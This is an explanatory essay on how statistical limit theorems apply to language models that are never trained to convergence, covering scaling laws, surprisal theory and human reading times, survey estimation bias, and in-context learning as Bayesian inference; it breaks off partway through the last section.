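# What limit theorems say about language models that are never fully trained

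## What consistency means, and why deployed language models never reach the limit

In statistics, a limit theorem describes what a procedure does as some quantity, usually the amount of data, grows without bound. The best-known example is the law of large numbers, which implies that the average of repeated rolls of a fair die approaches 3.5 as the number of rolls grows. Researchers have applied such theorems to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain why models state falsehoods and how they pick up a task from a few examples, and to argue that certain ways of training would produce AI systems that people could trust. Most of these arguments concern an ideal predictor that has seen unlimited text or has had unlimited computing power to learn from it. Nobody has built such a predictor, and training of real models ends well before that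 point, mostly because their developers choose to stop. Applying a theorem about the ideal predictor to a real model therefore requires a separate argument, which depends on which quantity the theorem takes to infinity.

### Log loss and KL divergence

A language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which the model assigns a probability to every finite string of units from a finite alphabet, and these probabilities sum to one. In current systems the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token probabilities follow by division. For example, the probability of "mat" after "the cat sat on the" is the total probability of all strings that begin "the cat sat on the mat", divided by the total for all strings that begin "the cat sat on the". An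 end-of-string symbol accounts for the chance that the text stops there. A neural network instead computes next-token probabilities directly from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the string's probability.

The standard training score for a language model is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, adjusts the parameters to lower the average log loss over a huge corpus. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the parameters with the lowest average loss are also the ones that make the whole corpus most probable. Statisticians call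 this choice of parameters maximum likelihood.

No predictor gets the loss on real text down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still pays 0.69 nats per toss. That unavoidable part is the entropy of the source. Whatever a model pays on top of it is the model's excess loss, and this equals the KL divergence from the true distribution p to the model's distribution q:

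KL(p ‖ q) = the average, over text drawn from p, of ln p(text) − ln q(text)

A forecaster who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has an average excess log loss of about 0.02 nats per toss. This excess is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q matches p. Because the average is over text drawn from p, mistakes about text that p never produces add nothing to the divergence, but it is infinite if q gives probability zero to any text that p does produce.

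### Consistency

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into an estimate. It is consistent if, for any margin of error, the probability of missing the target by more than that margin goes to zero as the sample grows. (This is unrelated to whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice.) For a language model, the target is p and KL divergence is the natural measure of error, so consistency means that the excess loss goes to zero as the corpus grows.

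Maximum likelihood has this property under certain conditions. The text must come from one fixed distribution, in pieces independent enough for averages to settle. The model family must contain p, a condition called realisability, but must not be so flexible that it can fit any sample. Training must also find the best parameters. Halbert White showed in 1982 that when the family leaves out p, which is called misspecification, maximum likelihood still converges, but to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from p. According to Cotterell, two decades of research on human reading likewise assumed that the right language model for studying readers is the one closest to the distribution behind the corpus. A theorem linking better text prediction to human reading times depends on that assumption, which Cotterell argues recent findings have undermined. The limit predictor is the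 one that training would reach with the unlimited resources a theorem assumes.

The condition of one fixed distribution fails badly in practice. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. They could not rank the results by loss on one fixed dataset, because the models had learned from different corpora, so they used a set of benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small by industry standards, but if the pattern holds at scale, much of the progress in pretraining has come from replacing one p with another that developers prefer. A consistency theorem covers only the approach to a given p.

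Even if the conditions held, consistency alone would put no constraint on any model that exists. For example, an estimator for the mean of some quantity could output 17, whatever the data, until the sample reaches 10^100 observations, and output the sample mean from then on. This estimator is consistent, because a limit depends only on what happens eventually, but it is useless, given that the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms.

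Adding a rate, which is how fast the error shrinks, does not help much by itself. The error of a sample mean typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The late-starting estimator has the same rate if the constant multiplying 1/√n can be as large as necessary, here around 10^51. To be informative about a sample that someone could collect, a theorem needs to be a finite-sample guarantee, with explicit constants and a stated probability of holding at a given n.

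Nobody trains a language model that learns nothing until its 10^100th token, and it would be unreasonable to suspect that a real model behaves this way. The reason is a long record of measured losses that fall smoothly as models and corpora grow. The limit theorem adds nothing to that evidence.

### Four different limits

"Enough training" can mean several things. If the corpus grows while the model's size stays fixed, the model approaches the best predictor possible at that size, provided that training finds it. If the corpus stays fixed and training continues, the model approaches the parameters that best fit that particular corpus, including its accidental patterns. If the number of parameters grows, the model can represent a wider range of distributions, eventually including one arbitrarily close to p, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

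Another limit arises after training, when the parameters are frozen. As a user adds more worked examples to the prompt, the model's predictions may settle on whatever rule produced the examples. The target is the task in the prompt rather than the distribution of text in general, and some researchers analyse the process as Bayesian updating. A proof about any one of these limits gives little information about the others.

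It can also matter which limit comes first. Take a toy case in which a model with k parameters and n observations has an excess loss of

1/k + k/n

In the excess error 1/k + k/n, the first term is the error from what k parameters cannot represent, and the second is the error from estimating k numbers from n observations. If n goes to infinity first, only 1/k remains, and it vanishes as k grows. If k goes to infinity first, k/n grows without bound for every n, so adding data afterward cannot fix it. When both grow together, the result depends on how fast k grows relative to n. With k = √n the excess is 2/√n, which goes to zero, but with k = n it is 1 + 1/n, which approaches 1.

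Unrestricted maximum likelihood is a less artificial example of the same problem. If the family contains every possible distribution, the best fit to a corpus puts all its probability on the strings in that corpus. Any new string gets probability zero, so the excess loss is infinite however large the corpus is. Very large networks do not behave this way in practice, because training stops before they have memorised everything and the optimiser seems more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the corpus equally well. A theorem that takes model size to infinity has to account for these effects of training, as theories of infinitely wide networks try to do.

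### Three sources of excess loss

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the excess loss into parts that respond to different remedies. Write L for the expected loss on fresh text. Let q_best be the best distribution that the family can represent, q_fit the one with the lowest loss on the training corpus, and q_out the one that training actually delivers. Then

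L(q_out) − L(p) = [L(q_best) − L(p)] + [L(q_fit) − L(q_best)] + [L(q_out) − L(q_fit)]

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. More parameters lower the approximation error but tend to raise the estimation error, as in the toy formula. More data lowers the estimation error. Longer training brings q_out closer to q_fit, but this does not always improve predictions. A model that stops training before it has memorised its corpus may predict new text better than the exact fit would, in which case the optimisation error is negative.

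Under a consistency theorem, the whole sum of errors goes to zero in the limit. A developer instead has to make that sum as small as possible on a fixed budget. Bottou and Bousquet showed that when computing time is scarcer than data, it is better to optimise roughly and use the time saved to train on more examples.

### Why developers stop early

Experiments on language models led to the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of a wide range of sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computation. For a given amount of computation, they got the lowest loss by training a very large model and stopping well before convergence, when its loss was still roughly 10% above its limit. Compared with the more traditional approach of training a smaller model to within 2% of its limit,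 this reached the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, but 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less computation.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that developers had been making models too large and feeding them too little text. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters, about a fifth of the text and a similar training cost. They summarised the runs in a formula:

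L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The term in N corresponds to approximation error. The term in D combines estimation and optimisation error, because in these runs a model that saw more tokens also took more training steps. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

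For Chinchilla itself, the size term comes to 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.08 nats per token, and the data term to 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.16. Together they put the model about 0.25 nats above the fitted floor. Halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

The formula also shows why stopping short of the limit is the right choice at every compute budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Minimising the loss for a fixed product gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which keeps the two error terms in a constant ratio. A bigger budget shrinks both terms but eliminates neither. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because small models are cheaper to run. These models have not converged either. Meta reported in 2024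 that even its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was still improving after 15 trillion tokens.

The figure of 0.25 is less certain than its two decimals suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The Chinchilla team later attributed the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early.

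| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (nats per token) | Original fit (2022) | Re-estimate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gap above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The re-estimate is probably better than the original. With its constants, the two sides of the optimum condition both come to about 0.028, so Chinchilla is almost exactly at the optimum, as its designers intended. With the original constants, they come to 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean Chinchilla should have been trained on much more text.

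The two fits give nearly the same loss for an existing model, but their floors differ by 0.13 nats, and using the higher floor shrinks the gap between the model's loss and the floor by more than a third. Such a difference is to be expected, because nobody has measured the entropy of the corpus and the floor, E, comes from extending a fitted curve to infinity. A different type of curve through the same points would give a different floor. The formula also can't show whether the order of limits matters. It gives the same floor whichever of N and D goes to infinity first, but only because it adds its terms. The runs used to fit it mostly used fresh text, so they don't show what happens when a huge model trains repeatedly on a small corpus.

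### Losses in 2026

For several years developers published little about the losses of their best models, until OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November 2026. The post reports log-perplexity (average log loss per token) on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. These losses can't be directly compared with Chinchilla's, because the text is code and the tokens differ.

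*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, the yearly drop should get smaller if model size and data both grow by a constant factor each year, because each error term in the law then shrinks by a constant percentage. For the curve to steepen, either the inputs must have grown much faster than before or better methods and data must have changed the constants.

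OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investments in computing, and less to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. On balance, he doubts that measurement problems explain the shape of the curve.

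OpenAI says it does not know the entropy of its test data, so we can only put bounds on how far these models are from their limit. Entropy cannot be negative, so the model with a loss of 0.76 is at most 0.76 above the entropy floor. When two models are tested on the same data with the same tokeniser, the unknown entropy cancels out of the difference between their scores. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's tokeniser and, according to thezvi, got 0.819. That model is therefore at least 0.06 above the floor, since another model scored that much lower. The best model has no such lower bound until a better model is tested the same way. OpenAI expects progress in loss to slow as models near the floor. The curve so far shows no slowing, but new methods that steepen it could hide the approach for a while.

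Developers may eventually stop training short of the limit for safety as well as economy. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. It proposes that developers agree on thresholds, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone.

### Post-training changes the target

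Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply to that proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. That stage has a large effect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

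For limit theorems the consequence is more basic than a loose link between loss and ability. Reinforcement learning has an optimum of its own, and the optimum is not p. In a common version, training maximises a reward for good answers minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the pretrained model in KL divergence. The best possible solution has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

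If two answers were equally likely after pretraining and one has a reward that is higher by 5λ, the model at the optimum gives that answer about 148 times as often as the other. With no penalty, the optimum is to give only the highest-reward answers, however rare they are in human writing. More post-training therefore takes a deployed chatbot further from the text distribution, not closer to the ideal text predictor, and a theorem about the limit of pretraining describes, at best, the chatbot's starting point.

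### What a small average error permits

Even without post-training, a model that has come very close to p may still be far from right about some things. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and simple arithmetic supports this objection.

Suppose the excess loss, averaged over all queries, is 0.00001 nats. A type of query that makes up one in a million of the total could then have an excess of 10 nats, since it would add 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats to the average, provided that the model is perfect on all other queries. If the right answer to such a query is all but certain under p, the model gives it a probability of about e^−10, or one in 22,000. A service that handles a hundred million queries a day would receive a hundred of this type each day and get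 nearly all of them wrong. At an excess of 0.25 nats per token, Chinchilla's gap under the original fit, the same arithmetic allows a 10-nat error on one token in 40.

The weights in that average come from the training distribution, so it can understate the error when use differs from training. If the rare type rises to 1% of what users ask, the average excess increases ten-thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.1 nats, with no change in the model. For a type that never occurs under p, the KL divergence can be zero no matter how the model answers.

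The other problem is length, because the KL divergence for a whole passage is the sum of the expected excesses for its tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that p and q give to any event differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. An excess of 0.05 nats is small for a single token, where it gives a bound of 0.16. Over 1,000 tokens, the same excess per token adds up to 50 nats, and the bound becomes 5. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so at that length the inequality rules nothing out, and the model's passages could be almost entirely unlike those that p would produce.

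This inequality guarantees that no property of a 1,000-token passage is off by more than 0.1 in probability only if the excess for the whole passage is at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 per token. Getting the data term alone that low would take about 10^26 tokens under the original Chinchilla fit and about 10^22 under the re-estimate. Chinchilla was trained on a little over 10^12. Neither curve is reliable that far out, but the shortfall is at least nine orders of magnitude under both.

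## Better text prediction and human readers: a consistency theorem put to the test

People slow down at words they did not expect. After "the cat sat on the", a reader passes over "mat" quickly and takes longer over "moon". Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, turns this into a formula. The surprisal of a word is its negative log probability given the words before it, which is the log loss that a language model would pay on that word. According to the theory, reading difficulty rises in a straight line with surprisal:

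difficulty = a × surprisal + b

Here a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that may depend on the preceding text. Researchers estimate difficulty from how long a reader's eyes rest on a word, how soon the reader presses a button to reveal the next word (self-paced reading), or brain activity. The straight line is well supported. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence for it from six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. Surprisal also predicts reading times in eleven languages.

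The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Researchers have usually used the distribution p behind a text corpus. If readers' expectations match p, models closer to p should predict reading times better. Reading is an unusually good test case because experimenters can compare what a consistency theorem leads people to expect with measurements that weren't used to train the models.

### Why the choice of language model matters

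Without such a choice, the theory has no content, because Cotterell shows that for almost any pattern of difficulty there is a language model whose surprisals reproduce it. The model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(−difficulty). Suppose only three words can come next, with difficulties of 1 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 4 for "moon". Their probabilities are then 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and their surprisals are 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35. Each difficulty equals the surprisal plus 0.65, exactly as the theory requires. The same method would work if "moon" were the easiest word. It requires only that the difficulty of ending a sentence doesn't grow too fast with the sentence's length.

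So the theory can be tested only if something other than reading data fixes the language model. The choice of p, which Cotterell calls the "corpus assumption", fixed it. He traces what he calls the scaling implication to this assumption. The implication is that as models of the corpus improve, their surprisals should track reading difficulty more closely.

### The theorem and its conditions

Cotterell derives the scaling implication from a consistency theorem for maximum likelihood. The standard proofs, including White's, do not check one of their conditions for distributions over strings of any length, but Cotterell's version does.

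The theorem assumes that the corpus consists of N strings drawn independently from one fixed distribution p, and that N goes to infinity while the model family stays the same. The family must be compact, which here means that whenever a sequence of its members converges, the limit is also a member. Families of language models can fail this condition. For example, suppose the first model in a sequence ends the text after each token with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. Each is a proper language model, but in the limit the text never ends, so every finite string has probability zero.

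The next condition, domination, prevents a few strings with very high loss from distorting the averages. Each string must have a bound on its loss that holds for every model in the family, and the average of these bounds over p must be finite. A simple way to meet this condition is to set a minimum for all next-token probabilities. If the minimum is one in a billion, the loss on any token is at most about 20.7 nats, so the bound for a string is proportional to its length. The condition then holds if strings from p have a finite average length. A neural network with bounded parameters has such a minimum. Because the minimum also applies to the end-of-string symbol, it rules out the limit in which strings never end.

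Finally, training must find the member of the family with the highest likelihood on the corpus. Under these conditions, the KL divergence from p to the trained model converges, with probability one, to the smallest value that any member of the family attains. The proof shows that for large N the average loss on the corpus is close to the expected loss for all members of the family at once, so the model with the lowest loss on the corpus must have close to the lowest expected loss. The theorem doesn't require realisability. It also doesn't require a unique best setting of the parameters, which neural networks lack because swapping two of their internal units can leave every prediction unchanged.

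Cotterell defines a score for how well a model's surprisals match reading difficulty, and proves that small changes in the model produce small changes in the score. If the model family has a single best member, the score therefore converges to that member's score, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Cotterell writes that the theorem concerns the best model in the family, not the output of any particular training run. Gradient-based training may settle on a worse solution, and developers often stop before it settles at all. Finding the best fit to a dataset is NP-complete even for a network with three nodes, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

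### Convergence without steady improvement

Even with a perfect optimiser, a model's match with readers would not improve steadily. Suppose people read as if a surname's surprisal were 8 nats higher than that of a common word such as "the". An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 assigns each word a surprisal of about 10.8 nats, so the difference is zero. After some training, the model has learned how often each word occurs and assigns "the" 2 nats and the surname 10. The difference is now 8, which matches readers perfectly. With far more text, the model learns to use clues in the context that readers miss, and the surname's surprisal falls to 6. The difference drops to 4 and stays there if the model has reached its limit.

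The model's loss fell at every stage, and its match with readers converged, as the theorem requires. But that match converged to a worse value than it had reached earlier.

The usual reading of the scaling implication also assumes that p predicts reading difficulty better than any other distribution does. This premise comes from the corpus assumption, and the experiments provide evidence about it. Even if the premise is true, the match with human readers could worsen temporarily, as long as it recovered by the time the model got close to p.

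### The fit to reading times peaks early

In most of the experiments, researchers predict each word's reading time from simple properties such as its length, then add a model's surprisals to the regression and measure fit by how much the prediction improves. In early work with small models, the models that predicted text better also fit reading times better.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in larger models. They compared 17 finished models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading data came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and ten people whose eye movements were recorded as they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fit these data worse than the one before. The trend was statistically significant in five of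 the six combinations of family and dataset (in the sixth, p = 0.07).

Cotterell cites this paper for a fit that improves with model size and then worsens, but within its three families the fit only worsens with size. The improvement appears in a companion study, Oh and Schuler (2023), *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, which used Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order and published snapshots from along the way. On both reading datasets, most of the models fit best after about 2 billion tokens, and the fit got worse as training continued to about 300 billion. At the peak, fit did not vary systematically with size, but by the end of training the larger models fit strictly worse.

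Oh and Schuler had to train new models, nearly all smaller than the smallest Pythia, to find a fit that improved with size. It rose up to a network with only two layers (successive stages of computation), far smaller than any model in ordinary use, and then declined.

The location of the peak also depends on how the model is trained. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small models with various batch sizes, meaning the amount of text processed between updates. The peak moved with the batch size, and in some models it came at around 64 million tokens instead of 2 billion. In three of four reading datasets, it coincided with the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads, components that look back at earlier words, for example to copy an earlier phrase. When Aoyama and Wilcox suppressed these heads during training, the later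 decline was milder. Batch size does not appear in the consistency theorem because it affects only how a model approaches the limit.

### Rare words

The decline comes mostly from words that large models predict too well. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) tested four model families on four reading corpora, adding the eye movements of people reading an Agatha Christie novel and a set of short passages. Smaller models generally fit the reading data better on all four. The regressions included word frequency, which the two earlier studies had left out. When they sorted the words into five groups by frequency, smaller models had the greatest advantage on the rarest fifth.

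For example, once "Elvis" has appeared, a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, whereas people take longer to read names than common nouns. In the comparison of 17 models, the smallest and largest members of a family typically differed by more than 2 bits (1.4 nats) on names, other nouns and adjectives, more than their average difference over all words. Larger models also use distant context more. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisals for rare words rose most in the largest ones.

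Another possible explanation is that large models had memorised the test passages. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training corpora for the texts of five reading datasets and found little overlap. They then trained three models, with 28 million, 70 million and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit worse on all five datasets. Training them on the test passages made the effect larger, so heavy overlap would matter if it occurred. The search could not detect paraphrases, and the three models are small, but memorisation now looks like a poor explanation.

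The effect extends beyond reading speed. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used 17 models to predict brain activity, measured through changes in blood oxygen. Larger models gave worse predictions in recordings of 78 people listening to stories (p < 0.01). A second dataset, from small groups reading short passages, showed the same trend (p < 0.05), but the trend was no longer significant when the researchers averaged over participants. The brain evidence therefore comes mainly from the first dataset.

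### Could the fit recover closer to the limit?

None of these models reached p, so the corpus assumption could still hold if the fit recovers later. Cotterell concedes in a footnote that if the model family leaves out p, the fit can rise and fall on the way to the family's best member, even though p itself would fit best. His conclusion requires the largest models to be approaching p, which he considers plausible given how flexible they are but has not proved.

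For the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the two versions of the Chinchilla formula give a loss of about 0.3 or 0.4 nats per token above the floor, a nontrivial gap. This is only a rough guide, because both versions come from a different corpus. The theorem does not rule out a recovery as the loss falls the rest of the way to the floor.

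The pattern of errors suggests that the fit is unlikely to recover, though. Large models already give names and rare nouns surprisals that are too low to explain the time people spend reading them. Closing the gap to p would lower the average surprisal further, and much of what is left to learn probably concerns rare words. For the fit to recover, the models' predictions would have to become more like a reader's while drawing on more knowledge that readers lack.

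### A closer match inside the model

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, object that earlier studies examined the wrong part of the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces its prediction. A method called the logit lens applies the final prediction step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Kuribayashi and colleagues used this method on 21 models and 15 datasets. On the newspaper editorials, surprisals from the second fifth of the layers improved the regression about 1.7 times as much as those from the last fifth. When they used the best layer for each model, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

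Choosing the best layer favours large models to some extent, because they have more layers to choose from (models ranged from 6 to 64 layers). But in the large models checked, typically around 80% of the internal layers beat the best final-layer result in the same family, so the finding does not depend on the choice of a single layer. However, in one task, where people pick the plausible next word from two options, larger models stayed strictly worse on the story dataset, and in several languages other than English the trend with size remained negative. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi et al., 2026) likewise got its best results from early layers when using the network's internal activity directly, though plain surprisal sometimes did better.

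This is good evidence that large models contain something resembling a reader's expectations. As Cotterell points out, it doesn't support the corpus assumption, because the scaling implication is about closeness to p. Training pushes the final layer towards p, and an early layer that matches readers better predicts the text less accurately. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers resemble a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone.

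### A cruder model with a better limit

Whether more text improves the match with human reading times depends on the family of models. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, counted word sequences in six corpora, the largest with trillions of tokens. Surprisals based on single words or pairs (bigrams) correlated best with reading times, and more text made those correlations very slightly better. For sequences of three or more words, larger corpora tended to give worse results. Pythia's predictions generally matched reading times best at the point in training when they most resembled these simple counts.

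Michaelov and Levy suggest that the eyes move too fast for anything richer. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and must start planning the next eye movement before they have fully worked out how the previous word fits in.

A family of bigram models is badly misspecified in the theorem's sense, since no bigram model comes close to p. Maximum likelihood still converges to the best bigram model, and on this evidence that model predicts reading better than large neural networks that are much closer to p. The theorem is correct for both families but has no bearing on which family's limit is more like a human reader.

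### Which corpus, and which readers?

Another reply is that researchers picked the wrong p. Cotterell allows that the scaling implication might still hold for models of conversational speech. Some evidence suggests that the source of the text matters. In Michaelov and Levy's counts, a lightly cleaned web crawl matched readers better than its size would predict, possibly because the other corpora had been filtered more heavily for quality. Developers now improve their models largely by changing the training text, without trying to make it resemble what readers have read, so newer models may be approaching an even less suitable p.

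The material in the reading experiment matters too. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-movement datasets. The table shows how much adding surprisal improved the log-likelihood of total reading times, averaged over the later part of training. The datasets differ in size, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

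| Reading material | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, larger models predicted reading better across the whole range of sizes. Genre alone can't explain this, because the trend was the opposite for English readers of a detective novel. Taken literally, the corpus assumption covers every passage that people read, so the declines in the other two rows are still evidence against it. But the result on the novel shows that large models aren't always worse at predicting reading, which weakens any general law drawn from the English experiments.

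### Replacing the corpus assumption

Some defenders of surprisal theory would call the decline bounded rationality, since readers would ideally predict as well as p allows but have limited memory and attention. Cotterell accepts this if researchers specify the limits in advance and on independent grounds. Otherwise they can invent a new limit for every awkward result, and the theory is empty again. He sees a promising start in models that forget part of the context in ways based on independent evidence about human memory. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues (2026) want a deeper change because they think surprisals from opaque networks cannot explain how people process language at all. Cotterell replies that they offer no criterion for which models count as opaque.

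Another proposal is to train models on about as much language as a child hears. This would no longer rely on the limit theorem. Cotterell notes that with so little text, the result depends mostly on the network's design, its starting parameters and the training method, and that someone would have to show that those resemble a human learner.

### Survey answers and a bias that more data cannot remove

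Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, and a similar theorem applies there. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, considers a study with several conditions, such as different wordings of a question, and asks how well a model can estimate the average answer in each. Like excess loss, the error splits into approximation, estimation and optimisation parts. For a fixed model family, more training data does not change the approximation part, which Yang calls representation bias. The estimation error goes to zero, and Yang assumes the optimisation error does too. The expected squared error in predicting one person's answer then converges to the natural variance of the answers plus the square of the bias.

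Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, and the model's bias is 5 points. Its squared error in predicting one person's answer approaches 400 + 25 = 425, only about 6% above the best possible. But surveys are usually meant to estimate the average answer, and the model is much worse at that by comparison. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 400/n, which equals the model's squared bias of 25 when n is 16. A survey of 17 people would therefore have a lower expected squared error than this model, even if the model had unlimited training data.

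Misread prompts add to the error. If the model mistakes one condition for another 10% of the time, and the true averages range from 30 to 70, its estimate can shift by up to 4 points.

Yang's main conclusion is that a well-calibrated model can match the best possible predictor of average responses, but only if its bias is negligible. A richer model family may reduce the bias, but this helps only if the training data represent the people in the study, as Yang's basic result assumes. If people who write online differ from the people a survey is about, a better model of online text will converge on the wrong average, and researchers can measure the error only by asking some real respondents.

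## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model can also learn from its prompt after training has ended. When prompted with "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gave its highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task, and the model's parameters didn't change, so the model must have inferred the task from the two examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to do it.

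One explanation is that a perfectly trained text predictor would do this by Bayesian updating. Suppose that each document in the corpus has a hidden task or topic, θ, that shapes its text. Then the true distribution p satisfies

p(next token | text so far) = sum over θ of p(θ | text so far) × p(next token | θ, text so far)

Here p(θ | text so far) is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given the text, computed from a prior by Bayes' rule. The prior is each task's frequency in the corpus. Since the equation follows from the rules of probability alone, a model that matches p exactly must make the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows every task and its frequency, however the network works inside. This result does not directly apply to a model that only comes close to p.

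### A theorem about very long prompts

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a theorem. It assumes that each document begins with a concept drawn at random from a prior. The concept determines a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. Under the concept for short biographies, for example, the hidden state might typically move from name to nationality to occupation.

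A prompt consists of n examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, followed by a question. The jumps between examples are unlikely in ordinary text. For instance, a biography rarely goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps could mislead a model about which concept the examples share.

The theorem assumes that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the corpus. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of a rival concept, relative to the right one, is

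(ratio of their priors) × exp(n × r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is negative if the rival explains the examples less well. At r = −0.3, every ten examples cut the rival's weight by a factor of about 20.

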